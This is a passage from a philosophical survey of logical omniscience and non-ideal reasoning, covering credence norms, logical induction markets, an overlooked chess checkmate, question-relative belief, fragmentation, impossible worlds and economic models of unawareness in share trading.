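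Dogramaci worries that a norm of this kind may require nothing. His target is a similar view by Robbie Williams, based on what "might" be true for a person. Someone might give rain tomorrow a credence of 0.5, snow 0.5, and "rain or snow" only 0.75. She seems to have added wrongly, but an observer can always say that she thinks it might both rain and snow. Pettigrew answers that ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate processes, so a person's credences can fail to match the worlds she has ruled out. He has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", which rules out every world where the implication fails. If he slipped and still had a credence of 0.5 in the implication, he would be violating the norm.

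Personal Probabilism may also be too strict. It requires a person to be certain of whatever is true in all the worlds she has not ruled out. Pettigrew thinks this is fair because a person cannot rule out every alternative without realizing it. But suppose the commuter read in January that the thousandth digit is odd and in March that it is not 1, 3, 5 or 7, and never put the two facts together. Only the cell for 9 is left, so Personal Probabilism requires her to be certain that the digit is 9. To let her remain unsure, Pettigrew would have to give her an eleventh cell, in which the digit is none of 0 through 9, and keep it until she noticed that it was impossible.

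### Why requiring the obvious steps is not enough

One might try to strengthen Hacking's norm by requiring people to respect obvious entailments and no others. But simple steps can add up to a complex inference, as Artemov and Kuznets observed, and Elga and Rayo show that this defeats the proposal for a single set of credences. Suppose each sentence in the chain A₁, A₂, ..., Aₙ obviously entails the next. If credence never falls at an obvious step, then

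P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ ... ≤ P(Aₙ)

so it cannot fall between the first sentence and the last either. Every line in a calculation of pi can be obvious given the line before, so the commuter would again have to know the thousandth digit.

Elga and Rayo propose giving a person several sets of credences, each coherent, for use in different situations. Two people might both know how to spell "dreamt", but only one can think of it when a crossword asks for a six-letter word ending in MT. The other can use the information to write an essay but not to solve the puzzle. As a person's attention shifts, new batches of obvious logical information become available to her, but she never needs all of them at once.

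Dogramaci keeps a single set of credences but changes Hacking's norm. He counts what a person is *in a position to know* as well as what she knows, because otherwise she could escape any requirement by refusing to believe things. She is in a position to know whatever follows by a simple step from what she knows, but not a remote theorem whose proof she has not seen. Following Gilbert Harman's advice not to clutter one's mind, Dogramaci requires a person to draw a conclusion only if she is considering it or ought to be. If Kelly knows that she is near a wild grizzly cub and that anyone near one is in danger, she ought to conclude that she is in danger, but she need not conclude that either birds fly or the moon is made of cheese.

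Dogramaci's rules also apply to changes over time. If the commuter is considering two propositions, can know that the second is true if the first is, and has less credence in the second than in the first, she must raise her credence in the second or lower her credence in the first. This largely avoids Elga and Rayo's problem, because she cannot consider 100,000 lines at once. She must accept the next line when she gets to it, but she need not already know the last one. Dogramaci leaves "simple" undefined, though he suggests that a list of familiar rules would be enough.

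*Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, by Skipper and Bjerring, measures an agent's ability by the number of inference steps, *n*, that she can perform. If each line of long division is one step, finding the fourth decimal digit of 355/113 takes five steps, so an agent with *n* = 5 can work it out but one with *n* = 4 cannot. The paper proves that if B follows from A in at most *n* steps, an agent with credence *x* in A can reach a credence of at least *x* in B through some chain of at most *n* steps. This does not constrain her credences before she reasons, so she need not be logically omniscient even if each step is obvious to her.

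Skipper and Bjerring's theory covers what an agent can infer but not what she should infer, as Francesco Berto and Mark Jago have complained. Skipper and Bjerring reply that formal theories don't specify which observations people should make either, and that someone who drew every inference within her reach would fill her mind with trivialities. Pettigrew regards their project and his as complementary. Skipper and Bjerring's describes how a person reaches a logical truth, while his covers how she should update once she reaches it and when the effort is worthwhile.

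Digits of pi are an easy case for this combined view because the commuter knows a method that is sure to work and roughly how long it takes, so she can compare the effort with the prize. Someone trying to prove a conjecture does not know which steps to take, or whether any proof exists. Eells was right that Hacking's norm is too weak to be a complete account of rational thinking. It rules out some combinations of credences given what a person has worked out, but she needs other rules to decide what to work out next.

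### A market in mathematical sentences

These norms don't explain why the commuter should have credence 0.1 in each digit instead of, say, 0.99 in 3. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, offer a reason that depends on what happens over many bets. Their algorithm gives a credence to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises its credences every day. It is easiest to understand as a market:

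1. A *deductive process* slowly lists theorems. Every theorem appears on the list eventually.
2. Every sentence is an asset. A share in it pays £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Its price on a given day is the algorithm's credence in it.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is any strategy that a fast program can follow, one whose running time on day *n* is at most a fixed power of *n*.
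4. Each day, a trader's holdings have a value in every world that is still *plausible*, meaning every way of marking sentences true or false that is consistent, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems listed so far.
5. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit.

The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no fast trader exploits its prices. This standard is weaker than the usual one for betting, which counts accepting even one set of bets that guarantees a loss as a fault. A logical inductor can make foolish bets for a while, as long as no fast trader can profit from its mistakes forever.

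To find such prices, the algorithm considers more and more traders and limits how much each can lose. It combines them into one trader and looks for prices at which this trader would gain almost nothing, whatever turned out to be true. Such prices always exist because the traders are allowed to change their orders only slightly when a price changes slightly.

The market eventually "outpaces the deductive process" (*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, 2016), learning a pattern before that process proves each instance of it. Suppose a slow program always prints an even number, but proving this for each new input takes a very long time. If the market kept pricing "the next output is even" at 50p, a trader could buy a share each time and make more and more money as the proofs came in. The price must therefore approach £1, even for outputs that the deductive process will not reach for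 a long time.

The digits of pi are harder, because they seem to have no pattern that a fast program could use. Suppose that each day the market prices the sentence "this digit is 7" for a new digit, one too remote for any trader to calculate in time. Suppose also that a tenth of these sentences are true, and that no fast strategy can pick out days on which the proportion is different. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price must then approach 10p. If it stayed at 15p, a trader could sell 1,000 shares for £150, eventually pay out about £100, and repeat this. The trader could limit its possible losses by waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones. If the price stayed at 5p, a trader could buy instead.

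So 0.1 is the right credence for a reasoner of limited speed, even though each of the sentences can be proved or refuted. If some fast program could predict the digits, a trader could use it to exploit a price of 10p, and the price would have to change. The theorem shows that the price must approach 10p if the digits of pi look random to every fast strategy, but it does not show that they look random.

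### One bet on one morning

The guarantees of logical induction apply only in the long run. If someone replaced the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader could gain only a finite amount from those days. On any particular day the prices may be badly incoherent, and the theory gives no date by which they will be good. The known algorithm shows that a logical inductor can exist, but it searches for its prices by brute force, which makes it far too slow to use for placing a bet. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, 2017), a conference paper on the same work, claims success at learning from experience only "given enough time to think".

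*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models fair bets on unproved statements and considers markets whose traders have limited computing power. MacFie connects this with Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs. In 1993 Zeilberger imagined a future paper reporting that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true with probability above 0.99999, and that certainty would cost $10 billion. MacFie points out that such probabilities would always be partly subjective.

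Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from credences to choices in 2023. Their agent faces a series of decisions, which may include bets on remote digits of pi. Fast programs recommend options and predict their rewards. The agent must keep testing each program and follow those whose options deliver the predicted rewards. It learns to value bets that look random at their average payout. If correctly guessing a remote digit wins £10, the agent would come to value the guess at £1. But this result, too, applies to an endless series of decisions.

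The commuter has only one bet to make, and her best reason for a credence of 0.1 is probably an ordinary statistical one. In the first million decimal digits of pi, each of the ten digits appears between 99,548 and 100,359 times. If she has read this and has no reason to think the thousandth place is unusual, she can treat her digit as a random draw from that million. Hacking's norm allows this but doesn't require it.

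## Overlooking a checkmate

Nobody expects the commuter to work out the thousandth digit of pi on the platform, but people also miss conclusions that are only a few steps away. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2026), in *Logical omniscience*, describes a weak chess player who makes a move without seeing that it allows checkmate in two. The mate depends on four facts:

1. Her opponent can move a bishop to a certain square.
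2. She then has only two replies, A and B.
3. After A, her opponent has a move that is checkmate.
4. After B, he has another move that is checkmate.

If someone explained this to her afterwards, none of the four would be new to her. She could see where the pieces stood and knew how they move. In Schwarz's view, she already had all the information but had not put it together.

If each side has about 30 legal moves a turn, the three moves that follow her own can go in about 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 ways. She can tell all of these lines apart, and if someone played one out on a board, she could say whether it ended in mate. But she can't go through them all before she has to move.

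Explaining the mate takes only two of the 27,000 lines, one for each of her replies. Checking that a move is safe takes 900, even if she always tries the right reply first. For each of the 30 moves her opponent might start with, she needs a reply after which none of his next 30 moves is mate.

Her mistake therefore looks like a failure to draw an inference. But some philosophers have tried to explain such mistakes by the questions a person has asked, and others by how she divides up her beliefs or by impossible situations she has failed to rule out.

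### Beliefs as answers to questions

On the standard model, to believe something is to rule out the possibilities in which it is false. Suppose A entails B. Then "A" and "A and B" rule out the same possibilities, so the model counts them as one belief. And anyone who believes "A and B" surely believes B. So on this model, anyone who believes A also believes B, however hard it is to see the connection.

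Seth Yalcin proposed that people hold beliefs only relative to a question. Hoek (2024) builds on this idea to block the argument in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*. He models a question as a partition with one cell for each complete answer. "What month is it?" has twelve cells, and "What is the date?" splits each of them into days. A belief consists of a question and the cells the believer has not ruled out. Two beliefs that rule out the same possibilities can then still differ if they answer different questions.

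In Robert Stalnaker's example, William III, who was king of England until 1702, believed that England could avoid war with France. That implies it could avoid nuclear war, but William had no view about nuclear war because he had no concept of it. He could ask whether there would be a war with France, a question with two cells. A finer question has three cells: nuclear war, some other war and no war. Someone today who believes that there will be no war can move to the finer question, where her existing belief rules out two of the three cells. She concludes that there will be no nuclear war, although she has learned nothing about France. William could not take this step, and economists would call him unaware of the possibility of nuclear war.

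Hoek's main rule is that a person's beliefs about a question must match her beliefs about every coarser question that it contains. This keeps some inferences and drops others:

| What she believes | What follows from it | Must she believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| It is 13 March | It is March | Yes, because the date question contains the month question |
| There will be no war with France | There will be no nuclear war with France | No, because this answers a finer question |
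| The wall is blue | The wall is blue or the lights are faulty | No, because this also distinguishes states of the lights |
| Hob is five foot five; separately, Nob is five foot six | Nob is taller than Hob | No, unless she has asked how tall both of them are |

The rule also forbids some contradictions. Nobody rational can believe both that Jill and Jack are over 21 and that Jane and Jill are under 18, since the two beliefs conflict about Jill's age. But someone could believe that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob and that Cob is taller than Hob. Any two of these beliefs bear on the question of one person's height, and they don't conflict on that question. The believer would find the contradiction only by considering all three heights together.

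On this theory, people reason by asking finer questions, and a finer partition can make an implication easier to see. Hoek takes an example from a psychological survey. Jack, who is unmarried, is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George, who is married. Asked whether an unmarried person is looking at a married one, 86% of people answered that there was no way to tell. The correct answer is yes, as most people see once they ask whether Kate is married. If she is, Jack is an unmarried person looking at a married one. If she isn't, Kate is an unmarried person looking at George, who is married. People need to distinguish these two cases to see the answer, but they don't need to know which is true.

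### When the coarser question is the harder one

The chess player's mistake does not fit this pattern. Yalcin measures how demanding a question is in bits, the number of yes/no answers it takes to pick out one cell. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal point out in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief* that "Is there a forced checkmate?" takes 1 bit, while "What is the position?" takes about 133. Yet a competent player can take in the position easily and may have no idea whether there is a forced mate. She may even know a method that is sure to give the answer, but it would take far too long. She lacks computing time, which the number of cells doesn't measure.

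Hoek's rule makes the difficulty worse. The rules of chess determine, for every position, whether one side can force mate, so each answer to the position question also answers the mate question. The mate question is therefore coarser. Since beliefs about a finer question carry over to the coarser ones it contains, a player who knew the position would have to know about the mate.

A second paper, *Idle Questions* by Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, makes the same objection with a debit card. Chip knows that his card's security code is 107. Every possible answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime, so on Hoek's account Chip must believe that it is prime, and also that it is the 28th prime number. Unlike William, Chip doesn't lack the relevant concept, since he may know what a prime number is and may even be wondering whether 107 is one.

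Hoek could reply that the player has many beliefs about parts of the position but none about the whole. He describes his own poor sense of direction this way. In a new city he learns the way from the hotel to the square, from the square to the museum and from the museum to the restaurant, but he still can't find a short way back from the restaurant to the hotel. A friend with the same information sees it at once because she has combined the routes into one map. A weak player may well know the board in pieces like this. But the reply doesn't cover someone who can describe the whole board correctly and still needs ten minutes to find the mate. It also doesn't help with Chip, who has only three digits to think about. If Hoek denied that Chip really believes his code is 107, he would have to say that people believe very little, since almost any belief has consequences they haven't noticed.

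### Beliefs in separate fragments

An older idea is that people have several sets of beliefs and act on different ones at different times. In 1982, David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he had never used all three together. Stalnaker also thought that a person could be in two stable belief states at once and act on one or the other depending on the situation. Each of these *fragments* is consistent and includes everything that follows from it, but a conclusion that needs premises from two fragments may be in neither.

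Elga and Rayo, who gave the example of Watson having seconds to solve Moriarty's logic problem, turned this into a theory of decisions. Their *access table* has a row for each situation a person might be in, listing the credences she acts on there. The person who can't think of "dreamt" for the crossword has one row for when she has the word in mind and another for when she doesn't. Her credence in the spelling is high in the first row and low in the second. Elga and Rayo take belief to be a feature of the whole table, so she can believe the spelling even while she is stuck and unable to use it.

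Their theory also describes how a person gets from one row to another by thinking. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true: "Either it is sunny and not windy, or it is sunny; and it is not both windy and sunny; and either it is sunny and windy, or it is windy." At first Watson thinks it might well be true. Then he works out that the first part amounts to "it is sunny" and the last to "it is windy", while the middle part rules out both together. Each time he attends to a part, he learns how its truth depends on that of smaller parts, and this information becomes available in every row of his table. By the end he gives the sentence no credence and declines the bet.

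Elga and Rayo treat each step as a choice, so Watson should look at another part only if he expects it to be worth the effort. (Chess programs need rules for the same decision, because they have to stop examining moves at some point.)

Suppose the chess player has a credence of 0.95 that her move is safe when she chooses it, but the four facts together imply that it isn't. If her credences in that row are coherent, her doubts about the four facts must add up to at least 0.95, as in the calculation of pi, which is an average of nearly 0.24 each. Elga and Rayo can again reply that she doesn't really doubt the facts, and merely can't use some of them while she is choosing a move. But then they have to say which ones, and she seems able to use any of them.

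Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds but still too crude. In a typical case, he says, the person can easily combine two or three of the facts and act on the result, and fails only when there are seven or eight. A model that just puts facts in different fragments doesn't explain why the number matters.

Watson's bet suggests a partial reply. In Elga and Rayo's model, information becomes available one step at a time, so a player who has taken three of eight steps has combined only some of the facts. On this account, her problem is that she stopped too soon. However, they assume for simplicity that the agent never forgets. A real player may work out what happens after A and lose track of it while thinking about B.

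The number of facts a person has to combine isn't a good measure of difficulty either. Hoek points out that a standard system of arithmetic has nine axioms, so a person can put them all together by joining beliefs eight times. The number of joins is the same whether she goes on to prove that multiplication gives the same result in either order, which is fairly easy, or to prove Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

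### Omniscience inside a fragment

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, raise a more basic problem. Suppose one of a person's fragments contains a few premises and the simple rules of inference she needs to reason from them. Since the fragment includes everything that follows from its contents, it also includes every conclusion those rules can reach from the premises, even one that takes a million steps. She is therefore still logically omniscient within each fragment.

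To avoid this, a fragmentation theorist could divide the mind so finely that premises and rules rarely share a fragment. But then it is unclear why people can make easy inferences. On this view, someone might know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, and still not conclude that it has many fountains. Bjerring and Tang also know of nothing in cognitive science that suggests such extreme division. Elga and Rayo can answer this second objection, because they don't claim that the rows of a table correspond to parts of the mind.

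They also rely on Stalnaker's idea that ignorance of logic and mathematics is really ignorance about words. Suppose someone knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but says she doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature. She doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. Similarly, Watson's credences can be coherent while he is unsure about Moriarty's sentence, because he is unsure how its truth depends on the weather. This is plausible for a long and confusing sentence but, as Mark Jago has objected, much less plausible for chess, since a player who misses a winning plan doesn't seem to have misunderstood any words.

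Hoek raises a different complaint in *Questions in Action* (2022). Mary's belief that beans keep her healthy is a good explanation of why she eats them every day. It would explain little if her beliefs guided her only under special conditions that had nothing to do with what she believed. Elga and Rayo partly anticipate this when they advise that the rows of a table should be fine enough to capture as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. A table with a separate row for every occasion would fit everything Mary did without explaining any of it. So the theorist who describes a limited reasoner has to choose a level of detail too.

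### Impossible worlds

Another approach lets the player give some credence to situations that could not occur. Jaakko Hintikka suggested in 1975 that people have to keep an eye on options that "only look possible". Jago's *Imagine the Possibilities* illustrates the need for them with Bertrand Russell's letter to the logician Gottlob Frege in June 1902. Russell showed that Frege's axioms led to a contradiction, and Frege changed his mind about his life's work. On the standard model, Frege could not have learned anything from the letter, because the contradiction followed from his own axioms. If his state of mind also included *impossible worlds*, in which all his axioms were true, he could use the letter to rule those out.

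The player might likewise have given credence to impossible worlds in which her move was safe. She would then be ignorant in the ordinary way, having left too many worlds open, although some of those worlds are impossible. This model easily avoids logical omniscience, but it is hard to say which impossible worlds to include.

Bjerring (2010), in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces*, presents this as a dilemma. If a theory admits every impossible world, it admits worlds in which it is sunny and windy but not sunny. An agent who takes such worlds seriously has no logical competence at all. The natural remedy is to exclude the worlds whose contradictions are obvious and keep the ones whose contradictions are well hidden. But suppose that every world is complete, so that each sentence is either true or false in it. Then excluding every world that simple steps can expose leaves only the possible ones:

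1. If a world is impossible, some chain of simple steps leads from sentences that are true in it to an outright contradiction.
2. If the contradiction is also true in that world, the world is obviously impossible.
3. If the contradiction is false there, some line in the chain is the first false one. It follows by one simple step from lines that are all true, so the world breaks a simple rule at that step.

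Either way, one simple step would expose a mistake in the world, however long the whole chain is. Once the theory excludes all such worlds, the agent is logically omniscient again. Bjerring concludes that a middle way is hard, if not impossible, to find.

Schwarz objects, less formally, that there is no plausible way to describe a situation in which the player's move was safe and to which she gave credence, because the player's problem is "one of access, not ignorance". In such a situation, the bishop might be unable to move there, she might have a third reply, or one of the final moves might not be mate, but she didn't believe any of these things. The only other option is a situation in which none of them is true and she still isn't in danger, and one easy inference would rule that out.

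Defenders of impossible worlds can reply to Bjerring by using incomplete worlds, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. The four facts could then hold in a world that leaves open whether there is a mate. Bjerring considered such models and found problems with them too. Defenders can also rank impossible worlds by how obvious the impossibility is. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, describe a proposal that counts "2 + 2 = 5" as a blatant impossibility and the failure of Fermat's last theorem as a subtle one. They grant that it describes agents who are competent without being omniscient. *Question relative knowledge for minimally rational agents* combines impossible worlds with the subject matter of beliefs to look for a standard in between.

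Bjerring later developed another reply with Skipper, a theory that counts the inference steps an agent can perform. On this theory, an agent can start with a badly flawed view of what is possible and still be competent, because she can correct it within a few steps. This suits the chess player better than any fixed list of worlds, since she could find the mate with more time. But none of these replies fully meets Schwarz's objection. They can represent her failure to see the mate only as uncertainty about the situation in front of her, and she was not uncertain about any part of it.

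### Information in the wrong form

Schwarz suggests that the trouble lies in retrieving information. A person stores a lot of information in various formats, and a task may require a particular format. She can fail because converting the information is too hard or because it is poorly indexed. A printed phone book, for example, contains the name for every number, but it is almost useless to someone who has only the number.

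Hoek gives an example of a person who has this trouble with her own memory. Juliet comes home to a note saying that someone called and sounded upset. The start of the phone number has smudged, but she recognizes the last four digits, 6300, as Romeo's and hurries to see him. He isn't in, so she goes to a phone booth to call him. She dials 212-529 and can't remember the last four digits, even though she recognized them as his when she read the note.

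Chess information is like this too. The player knows where each piece is and how it moves, but she may have to search to find out which of her own moves are safe. A stronger player who has often seen the same pattern of pieces may recognize the danger without searching, just as Juliet recognizes the number.

On this view, an explanation can help someone without telling them anything new. Schwarz explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* is 10*a* + *b*, which equals 9*a* + (*a* + *b*). Since 9*a* is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as *a* + *b*. He thinks she already knew each of these facts, but not in a form that answered the question.

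Hoek can reply that questions already capture differences of format. At home Juliet needs to know whose number ends in 6300, and in the booth she needs to know the last four digits of Romeo's number. These questions are different partitions of the possibilities, and she has an answer only to the first. Distinguishing them also lets Hoek predict when she will act on what she knows. For Hoek, a choice raises a question if the answer settles how good each option would be, and a belief guides her choice when it answers a question the choice raises.

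Kipper and colleagues argue that Hoek's own rules undermine this explanation. In the booth, Juliet faces the question "What is Romeo's number?" and has the partial answer that it starts with 212-529. She also believes that it ends in 6300, as an answer to the yes/no question of whether it does. The full number settles that yes/no question, so the larger question contains this coarser one. Hoek's rule then requires her to combine the two beliefs, so she should be able to dial the whole number.

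They add that a person may fail to retrieve something even when the question stays the same. Chip might recognize his code in a multiple-choice list but be unable to write it in a blank, or he might forget it when he is stressed or loud music is playing. They propose defining belief by what a person's methods of calculation and recall would let her do in time, under the conditions normal for that belief. Someone who tests whether 294 is divisible by 6 by first checking that it is even will also believe that it is divisible by 2, but someone who has memorized the multiples of 6 might not. On this account, the player has no belief that there is a mate, because her method can't find it before she has to move.

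This comes closer to the chess case than the other theories do, but predicting what a person will overlook now requires knowing what methods she uses and how fast they are, as well as what she believes. Schwarz would like a model that drops the assumption of instant access without going into such detail about the mind, but he isn't sure one exists. Elga and Rayo also expect that the facts about what is obvious to ordinary people will be too messy for a short mathematical description.

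Hawke and colleagues think that people miss consequences for several reasons, none of which reduces to the others, and this may be part of the difficulty. They combine two of the ideas above, that beliefs have topics and that knowledge comes in fragments, with a third, that learning something can destroy knowledge. In their example, Beth knows a theorem because her tutor told her. A usually reliable professor has also told her a second theorem, which is false. When she works out that the two contradict each other, she reasonably stops believing the first, so she no longer knows it, even though she reasoned correctly at every step.

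## A share sale in which each side is unaware of a possibility

The chess player who overlooked a checkmate could tell every line of play apart but had not worked out where they led. Economists have modeled people with the opposite problem, who never miss an inference but lack some of the concepts needed to describe their situation.

Their standard example is a sale of shares worth $100 each. The owner knows that someone may sue the firm, which would take $20 off each share. The buyer has never thought of a lawsuit. She knows that the firm may discover a new use for its product, which would add $20 to each share, and the owner has never thought of that. Each of them also knows that the other is unaware of the possibility he or she has in mind. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper introduced the example in 2006. In the version in Schipper's handbook chapter, the four combinations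 of lawsuit and innovation are equally likely:

| | Lawsuit | No lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | $100 | $120 |
| No innovation | $80 | $100 |

The owner considers only the lawsuit, so he thinks a share will be worth $80 or $100 and values it at $90. The buyer considers only the innovation, so she thinks it will be worth $100 or $120 and values it at $110. At a price of $100, both are glad to trade. Someone who considered both possibilities would value a share at $100 and expect neither side to profit.

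Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that ordinary differences in information cannot produce a sale like this. Suppose two people start with the same credences and then learn different things. If each is certain that the other wants to trade, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, neither expects to gain. Roughly, each takes the other's eagerness as a warning. The owner gets no such warning from the buyer. As far as he knows, only a lawsuit could change the price, and she hasn't thought of one, so he assumes she values a share at exactly $100 and doesn't care whether she buys. She assumes the same about him.

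A small tax could therefore stop this trade. If the buyer has to pay a tax of $1 a share, the owner can no longer think that she is indifferent, since nobody who valued a share at $100 would pay $101 for it. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proved that people whose credences come from a common source can't be commonly certain that they both strictly gain, even if they are unaware of different things. Schipper concludes that even a tiny tax rules out this kind of speculation. But the buyer still values a share at $110, so she might offer to buy despite the tax. The owner would then see an offer that he had thought impossible, and the theorem doesn't cover what he should conclude from it.

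### Why one list of states is not enough

The obvious way to model the sale is to give both people the same four states and say that the buyer is unaware of the event "there is a lawsuit". Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that this can't work. They made four assumptions, each of which sounds reasonable:

1. *Necessitation*: an agent knows whatever is true in every state.
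2. *Plausibility*: if she is unaware of an event, she does not know that it has happened, and she does not know that she does not know.
3. *KU introspection*: she never knows that she is unaware of a particular event. (She may suspect that she is unaware of something, but she can't say what.)
4. *AU reflection*: if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it.

Suppose the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit in some state, and call this fact U. By AU reflection, she is unaware of U. By Plausibility, she then does not know that she does not know U. But by KU introspection she does not know U in any state, so "she does not know U" is true in every state. By Necessitation, she therefore knows that she does not know U, contradicting the result from Plausibility. So she can't be unaware of the lawsuit in any state, and the same argument works for any other event.

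The problem comes from treating an event as only a set of states. "It is raining or it is not" is true in every state, and so is "the buyer does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit". The two statements therefore describe the same event, so anyone who knows the first also knows the second, even if she has never heard of lawsuits.

### A space for each agent

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper solved this by using several state spaces instead of one. The share sale needs four. The richest has all four combinations of lawsuit and innovation. The owner's space has two states, "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit", and the buyer's has "innovation" and "no innovation". The poorest has a single state that includes neither possibility. A state in a richer space corresponds to a state in a poorer one once we remove the details missing from the poorer space. For example, "lawsuit and innovation" becomes "innovation"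 in the buyer's space.

Whichever of the four combinations is actual, the buyer considers only the two states in her own space possible. When the owner thinks about what she has in mind, he uses the single-state space, because he knows that she lacks the idea of a lawsuit and he can't credit her with an idea he lacks himself.

All four assumptions of the 1998 theorem now hold, and the buyer can still be unaware of the lawsuit. "There is a lawsuit or there is not" is true in the richest space and in the owner's space, but neither true nor false in the buyer's. The same goes for "she does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit". Necessitation requires her to know only what is true in every state of every space, so she need not know either statement. The model drops the standard model's unstated assumption that every event is either true or false in every state.

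Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, instead weakens Plausibility. His model has a single space whose states can be partial. One state might specify what Ann does in a game but not what Bob does, and more detailed states refine it. An agent is aware of an event if she can split any state she is aware of according to whether the event happens.

Holliday distrusts Plausibility because many economists in effect use it as a definition, so that being unaware of something means not knowing it and not knowing that one doesn't know it. An investor might be convinced that a firm is profitable when it is really a fraud. She doesn't know that it is profitable, because it isn't. She also doesn't know that she doesn't know, because she thinks she does. By the definition, she is unaware of the idea that the firm is profitable, although she is relying on it. Holliday seems right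 that awareness and knowledge should be separate parts of a model. He adds that the investor may be overconfident partly because she is unaware of the kind of fraud involved.

### Perfect reasoning with missing concepts

Within her own space, the buyer reasons perfectly. If several things she knows imply a conclusion, and the conclusion brings in no new basic proposition, she knows the conclusion too. She knows every theorem she has the concepts to state. She is aware of any sentence, however long, if she is aware of each basic proposition in it. She could tell at once whether any set of beliefs built from Cherniak's 138 propositions was consistent.

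So whenever the buyer doesn't know something, it's because she lacks evidence or her partition lacks a distinction, never because she failed to draw an inference. The model therefore can't represent the overlooked checkmate, because the chess player had all the concepts she needed. It can't represent a trade-off either, since someone who moves from two cells to four has already worked out everything that the four imply. Economists designed it this way to study unawareness separately from other mistakes. But Schipper admits that the rule about long sentences is "not completely innocent", because people sometimes have all the separate thoughts and fail to connect them.

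Fagin and Halpern's older awareness logic can represent both kinds of failure. An agent's *implicit* knowledge is what an ideal reasoner with her information would know. The logic also gives her a list of sentences she is aware of, and her *explicit* knowledge is whatever she implicitly knows that is also on the list. The list can contain any sentences. It could include every fact about a chessboard but leave out "there is a forced mate". It could also include "A and B" but not "B and A", which might describe someone who reads only the first few results of an internet search.

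Halpern and Leandro Rêgo proved in 2008 that this logic can express the same things about knowledge and awareness as the model with several spaces, provided the list has to contain exactly the sentences built from certain basic propositions. Without that restriction, the logic can describe almost any gap in what a person knows, but it explains very little because the modeller has to put each gap in by hand. Schipper also finds it hard to make sense of implicit knowledge when the agent lacks the concept, as if Isaac Newton had known the theory of relativity without being aware of it.

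Another problem is that the logic can count a person as knowing something she has no way to work out. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic*, give the example of two students in a geometry exam who are asked whether a certain angle is 30 degrees, which it is. Both have learned all the facts they need, including that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. The first student has this fact in mind and finishes the proof, but it does not occur to the second, so she gets stuck.

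The answer follows from what the second student has learned, so she knows it implicitly. She is also aware of the claim that the angle is 30 degrees, because it is in the question. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she therefore knows the answer explicitly. Kubono and Tojo change the definition so that she can't tell apart two situations that differ only in something she is unaware of. She therefore can't tell the real situation from one in which a middle step of the proof is false. If that step were false, she couldn't rule out a different angle, so by their definition she doesn't know the answer. Their definition is better for the exam, but it deals only with steps that a student doesn't have in mind, and they set aside cases like the overlooked checkmate.

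### When a finer partition brings more knowledge

For the second student, becoming aware of one more fact would settle a question she already understood. Galanis (2011) built a model around this effect in *Unawareness of Theorems*, using an example from Sherlock Holmes. Someone has stolen a horse and killed its keeper, and Holmes and Watson want to know whether there was an intruder in the stable. Holmes notices that the dog did not bark and knows that if it did not bark, there was no intruder. Watson could have noticed the silence too, but he never thinks to ask about the dog.

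Watson's partition has two cells, "intruder" and "no intruder". If Holmes mentions the dog, each cell splits in two, and one of the four new cells, an intruder and a silent dog, is impossible. Watson can then infer from the dog's silence that there was no intruder. He could already ask whether there was an intruder, but he needed the finer partition to answer. Galanis calls this property *Awareness Leads to Knowledge*.

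Watson also wrongly concludes that Holmes, like him, doesn't know whether there was an intruder. He can think of several ways Holmes might have found out, such as asking a policeman, and he knows that Holmes used none of them. The model of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper can't represent this mistake. Two different states become "no intruder" in Watson's space, one where the dog was silent and Holmes knows the answer, and one where it barked and he doesn't. In their model, what Holmes knows in Watson's space would have to match what he knows in both states. Galanis describes Holmes's knowledge separately in each space, and the description in the richer space is more accurate.

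In Galanis's model, two people who start with the same credences can agree to disagree and trade because one knows a theorem that the other has never considered.

His result runs opposite to the trade-off, since Watson makes a finer division and also sees more of what follows, much as people solve the puzzle about Jack, Kate and George once they ask whether Kate is married. But Galanis assumes that everyone reasons perfectly about whatever they are aware of, so more awareness can never make Watson reason worse. This assumption hardly matters when the dog is the only new thing Watson has to consider. If he had started asking about thirty details of the stable yard, he would have had more than a billion combinations to consider and might never have got to the dog. A new distinction helps most when a short inference leads from it to something the person wanted to know, as with the one Holmes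 picked out for Watson.

### Telling the buyer about the lawsuit

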